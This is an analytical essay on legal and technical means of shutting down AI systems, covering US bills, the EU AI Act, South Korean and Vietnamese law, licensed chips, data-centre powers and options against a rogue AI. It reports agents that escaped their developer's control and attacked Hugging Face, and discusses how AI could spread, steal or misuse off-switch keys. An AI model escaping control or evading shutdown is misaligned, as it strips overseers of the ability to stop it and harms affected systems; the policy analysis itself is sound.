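Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine models under the draft. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

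Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft puts ideas from the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* into legislative language. He said it did not include everything the company would like to see in law, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. The criticism is fair, since a draft that reaches congressional offices can become the starting point for a compromise.

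The draft allows action before anyone is hurt, which the AI Kill Switch Act often does not. But its high threshold would probably have kept it from stopping either of the summer's events. Anthropic had shown that eight other models could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, which would have made it hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The July agents had escaped their developer's control, but a judge would have needed evidence that they were about to kill or seriously injure dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage.

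### Should an agency or a judge act first?

An agency can act within hours, as the Commerce Department did in June. A court that decides every question afresh takes longer, because it needs evidence, a reply from the company and probably a hearing. Judges grant temporary orders within a day in other kinds of emergency, but even that would have been too slow for the July agents, which spread through Hugging Face's systems in about half a day. An agency would usually be too slow as well, because it must first learn of the attack and then consult two other parts of the government. Only the company can stop such an attack in time. A government order matters more when the danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act, and a day spent persuading a judge then does less harm.

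The two approaches also fail in different ways. If the Secretary wrongly shuts a model down, the company may wait a week for an answer to its petition, and longer for a judgment, and the model stays off throughout. If a judge wrongly refuses to order a shutdown, a dangerous model keeps running. Anthropic's draft makes a wrongful refusal more likely because it directs the judge's attention to the downsides of a shutdown.

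Congress could combine the two proposals by letting an agency's shutdown order take effect at once but lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. This would keep most of the AI Kill Switch Act's speed and remove its worst feature, the power of one official to keep a model off indefinitely. Neither proposal contains such a rule.

### The argument over a government switch

Among the act's supporters, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Lieu wrote in his op-ed that the government had to improvise in June with "a blunt trade instrument". He compared the new power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that companies able to control their agents would also win more customers, since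 "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

The sponsors also cite a poll in which, by their description, 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. This is weak evidence that voters also support letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown, which is the more disputed part of the bill.

The day after the bill's introduction, the conservative site Townhall published *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), which warned in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill guards against this by requiring the Secretary to identify an incident, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress, and by allowing the company to go to court. But the Secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred, and the definition of loss of control covers many ordinary malfunctions. Nonpublic information that a company submits is also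 exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence for an order.

Worries about political misuse have some basis in how the government has treated Anthropic. EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote that the Trump administration had repeatedly singled out the company for arbitrary rules and sanctions after it resisted the use of its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. A federal district court blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and a directive telling every federal agency to stop using its technology. The court considered these broad measures likely unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The ruling shows that judges can restrain an administration that punishes a company, but under the AI Kill Switch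 Act the company's model would be off while they considered the case.

The June directive led critics of heavy regulation to different conclusions. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that unexplained orders would make companies slow to release new models, and likened the threat to a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Congress should pass a framework because the officials involved lacked constraints. Both arguments predate the bill, but they suggest that it would reduce arbitrary power only if it narrowed what officials may do. The AI Kill Switch Act adds a power with some limits and leaves the export-control power as it was, so a hostile administration could use whichever suited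 it. Anthropic's draft would at least keep other agencies from intervening, although that would protect reckless developers as well as mistreated ones.

A shutdown mechanism could also be hijacked. A criminal or a hostile state that learned to trigger it could take a model away from thousands of customers at once. The bill lowers this risk in one respect, because it leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no remote control. An attacker would have to break into the company or send it a convincing false order. A false order could plausibly work, since the agent that Shapira and colleagues described shut itself down for an impostor. The bill contains no rule on authenticating orders or protecting the switch. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. As a cybersecurity agency, it is well placed to cover authentication and protection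 of the switch, but companies could ignore the standards.

Stopping a widely used model would also interrupt the services that depend on it. When CISA writes its rules, it must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it may require companies to be able to move work to a backup. These provisions do not apply to the emergency order, which must be proportionate to the incident but not to the disruption a shutdown would cause. A Secretary could therefore order a full shutdown after a serious incident without having to consider the hospitals that use the model. A sensible Secretary would consider them anyway, but an amendment requiring it would add almost no delay.

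### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If that fails, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence in the new Congress as chair of the House Democratic Caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu said on 1 December that Democratic control of the House should bring more hearings and votes on AI. Lieu also plans to release a second bill before the end of the year, with federal standards on safety, testing and disclosure that states could strengthen.

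The AI Kill Switch Act has rivals in both chambers. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, focuses on outside evaluation of companies and their models. As introduced, it would bar states from adding new obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but Trahan proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, have been preparing a bill on catastrophic risks, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reported that, according to Punchbowl's sources, disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on that bill on hold. Anthropic objected, among other things, to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

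## Stop buttons and recall powers in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam

Congress is considering whether to create a shutdown power, but a few other legislatures already have. Perez found binding rules on stopping AI systems in seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in the survey: the EU's AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. A rule counted if it let an authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required companies to build systems that people can stop.

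Four of the seven laws act on a service or its use. The Chinese measures of 2023, for example, require a provider to stop generating and transmitting illegal content. The Californian law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling. Only the AI Act, the Vietnamese law and the older of the two South Korean laws provide for halting an AI system in operation.

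Seven out of forty understates how much law there is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem. Another twelve are international documents, technical standards and company policies, most of which are not binding. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out those twelve gives seven out of sixteen. The survey also excludes laws on particular industries, such as a Texas rule requiring the state to suspend or restrict unsafe self-driving vehicles. Still, only three general laws cover halting a running system, and each has a serious gap.

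### Two layers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. The furniture maker's purchasing agent belongs to neither group, so it would not need a stop button.

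Part of the Act covers stopping a high-risk system where it is in use. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must enable a human overseer to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

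The other layer governs whether a system may stay on the market. National market surveillance authorities can have a dangerous or non-compliant system withdrawn or recalled, and the European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Provision | Who acts | What they may or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | May interrupt it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
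| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Must suspend its own use if it has reason to see a risk | The same dates |
| Article 20 | The provider | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act | The same dates |
| Articles 79 to 83 | The national authority | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The Commission | Can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

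The two layers barely connect. Perez points out that no public authority has power over the stop button. An authority can intervene in a system that is already running only because the Act's definition of a recall includes taking the system out of service or disabling its use.

### What applies in December 2026

The stop button was due to become compulsory in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with most of the other rules on high-risk systems. Its main stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up the required national authorities.

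The authorities' own powers did take effect in August, but for now they are of little use against high-risk systems. Article 79 lets an authority act against a system that breaks the Act, but most of the requirements a triage system could break do not apply yet. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are dangerous anyway. The rule that determines which systems are high-risk has also been postponed, so an authority probably could not use Article 82 before December 2027.

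An authority can already use Article 79 against a system that breaks one of the Act's outright bans. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered systems designed to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. As worded, this exemption covers the whole Act apart from the bans, so it seems to remove the recall powers as well as the stop button requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include systems built for public hospitals.

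### A triage system that misjudges patients

Suppose a hospital installs a triage system that came on the market in mid-December 2027, just after the rules began to apply. The system's provider bought the underlying model from another company. Assume the system is not a medical device, because a second set of rules would then apply too. On Monday 10 January 2028, a nurse notices that the system is ranking patients with chest pain below patients with sprained ankles.

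The nurse may press the stop button if the hospital has assigned that nurse to oversee the system. Otherwise the nurse has to find the colleague who has that role. A blank screen is not a safe state when patients are waiting, so the staff also need the current list of patients and a way to rank them by hand. The Act's rule on the button mentions neither the list nor the manual ranking.

If the hospital has reason to think that the system may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must itself suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". The Act does not define this phrase in hours or days. The suspension applies only to that hospital, so others can keep using the same system.

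Suppose a patient whom the system ranked too low has died. This is a serious incident, so the hospital must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The provider must also report to the authority within ten days, or by 20 January if it learned of the death at once. The deadline is 15 days for most other serious incidents, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must also correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately and tell the other hospitals, which may not hear of the problem until then.

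The authority can start evaluating the system as soon as the hospital's message arrives, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period that it chooses, up to 15 working days. The authority itself can impose a ban or recall only if the provider fails to act in that time. If the evaluation takes two weeks and the provider gets the full 15 working days, the authority can't do this until 15 February, five weeks after the nurse noticed the problem. It could act much sooner by giving the provider a single day.

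Even if the system complies with the Act, the authority, after consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, can require the provider to remove the danger. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties notify one another of a problem but not the order in which they act on it. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

The authority would have even less control if one company had made both the triage system and the general-purpose model behind it. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most such systems instead of the national authorities. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office can act sooner, since the provider must report serious incidents directly to it and it can act on its own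 initiative, but four months is a very long time for a request about a triage system to wait.

If the hospital set a general chatbot to triage patients, it would become the provider and take over the provider's duties, although another company would still be running the model. The amendments require the original provider to disclose known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. They do not require it to help stop the system. Perez warns that the duty to act can move this way to the party less able to stop the system.

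### The Commission's power over models

Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even though the power is worded as a request. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, but it cannot issue orders itself.

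This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The Commission would not have to present the danger as a matter of foreign access, as the Commerce Department did. But the power covers a model's availability on the European market, so it would not have helped against the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. One of the risks it lists is that people may lose the ability to shut a model down. Signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they make that judgment themselves.

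### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had a shutdown clause since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The request can go to the developer, provider or user of the technology, who must comply unless there is good cause not to.

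For the hospital, this would be much faster than the European procedure. The health minister could make the request on the Monday, without first finding that anybody had broken a rule or giving the provider time to correct the fault. But the trigger is too narrow to cover a purchasing agent emptying a company's bank account, or agents stealing data from another company's servers.

The chain of command is also unclear. The health ministry supervises hospitals and the science ministry is responsible for the shutdown rules, but the Act puts neither in charge. The health minister might ask the hospital to stop using the system while another minister asks the provider to keep it running for everyone else. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no institution behind it, could work in a real emergency. One argument for spreading the power is that the agency that knows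 a sector best can act without waiting for another to agree, but each agency may also assume that another will act.

A company may also have no emergency shutdown function to activate. The science minister can recommend that companies build one but cannot require it under Article 60. A company without one could plausibly argue that this is good cause for not complying.

South Korea's newer AI Framework Act does not fix this. It took effect on 22 January 2026, and *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the world's first fully implemented AI law to apply across all sectors. Operators must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and the science minister can order them to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

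### Vietnam's power of suspension

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is clearer about who does what. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. The competent state agency verifies what happened and can require a temporary suspension or a recall "when necessary", even if the company has not yet had a chance to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law in the survey.

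The agency can act before anyone gets hurt. Under the definition in Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law*, a serious incident includes an event that only risks significant harm to life, health, rights or property. The nurse's discovery about the chest-pain patients would be enough, even if nobody had died. The definition also includes risks to public order, according to the translation on baochinhphu.vn, the government's news portal, so officials could misuse it against a chatbot whose answers they disliked.

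A Vietnamese decree issued in May gives companies 72 hours from discovering a serious incident to submit a preliminary report, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows a week longer after a death. The agency may struggle to check a company's account because, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the decree's documentation rules generally do not require providers to disclose their source code or model parameters.

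Under a separate rule, systems that were already running in March 2026 have 18 months to comply with the law if they are used in healthcare, education or finance, and 12 months otherwise. In the meantime, the authority can suspend or terminate them if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. The EU takes almost the opposite approach, since its exemption for older systems seems to prevent authorities from acting against them.

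### Who should judge that a stop is needed

Perez criticises these laws for often leaving the regulated company to decide whether the threshold for stopping has been reached. In the European example, the hospital decides whether it has reason to suspend the system. It monitors the system by following the provider's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent way to find risks that those instructions don't cover. Perez finds only two rules in the survey that let an outsider order a stop because of the danger itself: South Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's rule for older systems.

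That count seems too low. Article 82 of the AI Act lets an authority act against a system that complies with every rule if the authority finds it dangerous. Vietnam's Article 12 gives an agency a similar power over incidents that have not yet harmed anyone. The hospital's discretion is also limited, because its duty to stop under the Act depends on whether it had reason to see a risk, not on whether it believed there was one. If an authority later found a dozen complaints from nurses in the hospital's files, it could conclude that the hospital should have stopped sooner.

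The criticism is more convincing about the first days of an emergency, because the authority usually does not know about the problem until the hospital or the provider reports it. A later finding against the hospital does not help the patients who arrive in the meantime.

Even so, there is a good case for letting the people who run a system decide first. The nurses can see the patients, whom the authority knows only from a report. The hospital knows whether it has enough staff to triage by hand that night, and if it doesn't, stopping the system could be more dangerous than keeping it running under close supervision. The hospital can also stop the system at once and restart it when satisfied, so a false alarm does relatively little harm. If it needed an official's approval, it would stop the system later and probably less often.

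These reasons support letting the hospital stop the system whenever it wants, but they are much weaker support for letting a company decide to keep a suspect system running. A provider loses sales from a recall, and a hospital that suspends a system may have to explain why it bought it. In Perez's study of AI incidents, voluntary decisions were the most common kind of stop, but far more often nobody used an available stop.

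The people closest to a system can also miss a pattern. Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage system, and in each one it ranks one heart-attack patient a month too low. Each hospital would see an occasional mistake of a kind that nurses also make, while anyone with the records of all 40 would see 40 a month. The provider is the most likely to have those records, but it also has the most to lose from a recall.

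Perez proposes three changes to the AI Act that would give more weight to what deployers know. Deployers should have access to the provider's testing records for the system. They should report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. And if a deployer has credible evidence that the system may need to be stopped, the authority should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

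The second change would cost almost nothing. The third would close the largest gap in the hospital's case, the lack of a deadline for the authority's evaluation. Patients and their families would still have little influence, since an authority only has to take their complaints into account. A deadline would help only if the authority had the staff to meet it, and the European Union postponed the stop button partly because some of those authorities did not yet exist.

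## Off-switches in chips and data centres, and shutdown across borders

Under EU, South Korean and Vietnamese law, an authority orders a company to stop its system and relies on the company to comply. This fails if the company refuses, has lost control of the system, or operates in a country where the order has no force. The authority would then have to act on the machines themselves, through the chips, the data centre or the network.

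### How a chip licence works

A chip licence would make AI chips stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their permission to run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), mainly as a way to enforce export controls. Under its plan, each chip would contain a security module, a protected component that checks for a current licence and blocks the chip if there isn't one. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the renewals, much as a software company issues product keys.

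A single module is a single point of attack for anyone who has the chip on a workbench. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads the job over thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks. Each one controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the function it controls does not work.
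2. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authoriser, whoever that is.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The result is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key that is part of its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

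The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the random number is different each time. Taking the chip apart doesn't help much either, since the public key can check signatures but cannot make them.

Unlike an ordinary off-switch, a licensed chip works as a dead man's switch, stopping unless somebody lets it continue. Petrie considers this necessary because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. A company that ignores an order, or an agent that has taken over its own server, also cannot keep the chips running for long, because neither can produce the required signature.

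The drawback is that chips also stop if the authoriser's computers fail or somebody cuts a cable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair the connection or carry the new licence to the data centre on a storage device. But if a chip gets a licence for three days of continuous work on Monday morning, and the authoriser decides later that day to stop it, the chip can run until Thursday. By comparison, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours.

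A chip licence is therefore too slow to be the first response to an attack like that one. It is more useful for keeping chips off once they have been stopped. The allowance resets to zero at power-on, so cutting the electricity would cancel whatever remained of it, and nobody could then restart the chips without the authoriser's consent.

Another drawback is that the licence covers everything that runs on the chip. If a hospital's triage system and a dangerous model share the same chips, refusing to renew the licence stops both. Petrie thinks later versions could permit only particular model weights or particular kinds of work.

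### How far such chips exist

Nobody has yet put this into practice for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention chips.

Many of the components already exist. An iPhone refuses to install unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the features a licence would need. However, manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a rich and determined owner who can open up the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build in that protection.

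Petrie's design seems to need little space on a chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state that had helped to design or manufacture the chips would be harder to defend against.

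The larger problem is time, because new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer to displace the old. Chips already in data centres would keep working without a licence. CNAS proposed starting with an update to the firmware, the low-level software on a chip, and adding inspections to catch tampering. This would be quicker than waiting for new hardware but easier to defeat. It would still be better than nothing for chips whose owners mostly obey the law.

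### Who holds the signing key

Petrie suggests that a national regulator or the members of an international agreement could decide on licences, but leaves the question open. The choice matters because whoever controls the key can halt every chip that depends on it by not issuing new licences.

A government could use that power for coercion, such as by threatening to let another country's licences lapse during a trade dispute or by putting pressure on a company it disliked. In June 2026 the US government had to put its order in writing and needed Anthropic to carry it out. If officials had held the key to Anthropic's chips, they could have just withheld a licence renewal. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid chips with this risk, and some might buy from a supplier that didn't require licences.

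A thief who copied the key could sign any number of licences, and the off-switch would no longer work. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop permanently. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing them all but makes theft easier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses a global off-switch, adds that a misaligned AI could use the switch to shut off other AI systems.

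To guard against key theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. For example, regulators in five countries could each hold a key, and a chip would accept a licence signed by any three of them. No single government could cut off a rival, because the other four could renew the licence without it. A thief with two keys could not sign a valid licence, and if two keys were destroyed, the other three holders could still sign one.

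| Signatures needed, out of five | Holders who must refuse in order to halt the chips | Keys a thief must steal | Lost keys that renewals can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Four | Two | Three |
| Three | Three | Three | Two |
| Four | Two | Four | One |
| Five | One | Five | None |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder and a halt easier. If four out of five signatures are required, any two governments could stop every chip in an emergency, but they could also threaten to do so to extract concessions from the others. Requiring three out of five protects about equally against theft and this kind of coercion.

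If each of the five keys had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least three would be only about 0.12 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, though. Regulators that stored their keys on the same equipment would all be exposed to its flaws, and close allies might all give in to pressure from the strongest of them.

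### Powers over data centres

Cloud companies can already suspend an account, restrict a customer's access to chips or refuse to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as feasible now but notes two limits. Customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and a company that owns its servers doesn't depend on a cloud provider.

A clause that Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted for a British cybersecurity bill would have dealt with the second limit. Its supporters included Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers create a "last-resort" power to shut down a data centre, or particular AI systems running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise a network, and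 that this was reasonably likely to cause a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

The clause covers several things that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Data centres would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations. Ministers would have to give Parliament their reasons within seven days. If officials closed the premises or switched systems off themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

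The clause also has weaknesses. It doesn't tell the minister to weigh the harm to a data centre's other customers. It also applies only if the AI system behind the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so an attack by an unreleased research model might not qualify.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's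 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

This objection is sound against a national ban on a model, since a criminal abroad could go on using the model against British targets, but it is a poor reason not to stop a particular system in a British data centre. If agents on servers outside London were breaking into hospital networks, cutting those servers off would stop those agents, whatever anyone was running in another country.

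In October the government proposed its own changes to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection could reveal a danger earlier, but a foreign company's servers would still be beyond British officials' reach.

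### When a system has spread

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists measures for an emergency in which an AI system has escaped its operator's control. The first is to find the hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. If the system is confined to a few data centres, shutting it down is fairly straightforward. If it has copied itself to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding all the copies may be impossible.

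A second group of measures would slow the AI system's spread. Cloud companies, banks and freelancing websites could check that each customer is a real person, which would make it harder for the system to rent servers, move money or hire people. Officials could also ask the public not to help it. Power grids, stock markets and supply chains should have their own fail-safes, so that a failure in one place doesn't bring down the rest.

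Barnett and colleagues mention cutting off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic weapons and launching large-scale cyberattacks on infected machines as last resorts, but they are unsure whether any would work. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three extreme options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength, so the data centres might survive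 while the power grid did not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would require a great deal of cooperation. One method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in US territory. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to have the big backbone networks withdraw the routes that traffic follows, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States.

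The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables in use or planned, too many to disconnect physically. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would suffer badly, and the AI would still exist on every machine it had reached. The people trying to remove it would have to organise the work without the internet.

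The third option is to release other AI programs, some to compete with the rogue system for computing power and others to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and these programs could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, and that preventing the spread matters most. If authorities know where the system is, they can do much less damage by cutting power to only one data centre or region. But locating it may be the hard part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that when participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents, identifying who or what was behind it emerged as a key need. OpenAI did not realise at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

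### Published and stolen weights

A system doesn't have to escape in order to exist in many places, because some developers publish their weights.

An owner can still switch off a particular system. If the furniture maker ran its purchasing agent on a downloaded model, it could shut down both the program and the model without calling the developer, which is easier than with a hosted model. Shutdown is harder when the person running the copy doesn't want to stop. The developer can't block requests to that copy, and an official who ordered a recall could only have the download page removed.

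OpenAI struggled to find every place where its research model was running on its own computers. A stolen copy would be much harder to find, because it would be on somebody else's computers and the thief would have every reason to hide it.

Chip licences could help if a model is too large for ordinary computers, but only on newer chips and only if the licence could distinguish between models. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre chips, so a model small enough for a home computer would escape them. Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each possible measure is. They give the lowest rating, which means no working prototype exists, to models that run only on approved hardware and to models that nobody can retrain for a dangerous purpose. They give the highest rating to restricting the release of weights and giving selected users controlled access.

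The measures that are ready must therefore be taken before a model's weights are published. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a model crosses one of the possible danger thresholds if publishing its weights would leave the world unable to implement an off-switch. It seems sensible to check this before every release of a very capable model. But restricting release leaves customers exposed to orders that cut off access. Those who depended on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June, while a company with its own copy of an open model would have been safe.

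### Asking other countries to stop

Even a government with full control of its own data centres would have to ask other governments to deal with theirs. The campaign group ControlAI wants companies, governments and the world as a whole each to have a switch, meaning a set of procedures more than a device. In its *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a world leader with evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders. Each country would then shut down any system trained with a similar amount.

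ControlAI proposes a drill in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who doesn't take part. The model for the drill is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. Losing these services for ten minutes a year would be a minor inconvenience for most users, though a hospital would need to prepare for it. The drill would force every company to find out where its models are running. But it wouldn't show that a country had switched off a secret data centre, or settle what to do when leaders disagree about the evidence.

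Computing power is a convenient threshold because a government can measure it without examining the model. But it is also crude, because shutting down the systems above the threshold would stop many harmless ones and miss a smaller one that was dangerous for some other reason.

China, whose cooperation any global switch would need, has begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into four levels of severity and follow the four phases that the country uses for other disasters: prevention, monitoring for warning signs, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers commit in advance to safeguards that apply when a model reaches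 a dangerous level of ability. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Such commitments belong to the first two phases, while an emergency shutdown belongs to the third and the decision to restart to the fourth. Other countries would most need to know whom to call, and what that contact could do, during these last two phases.

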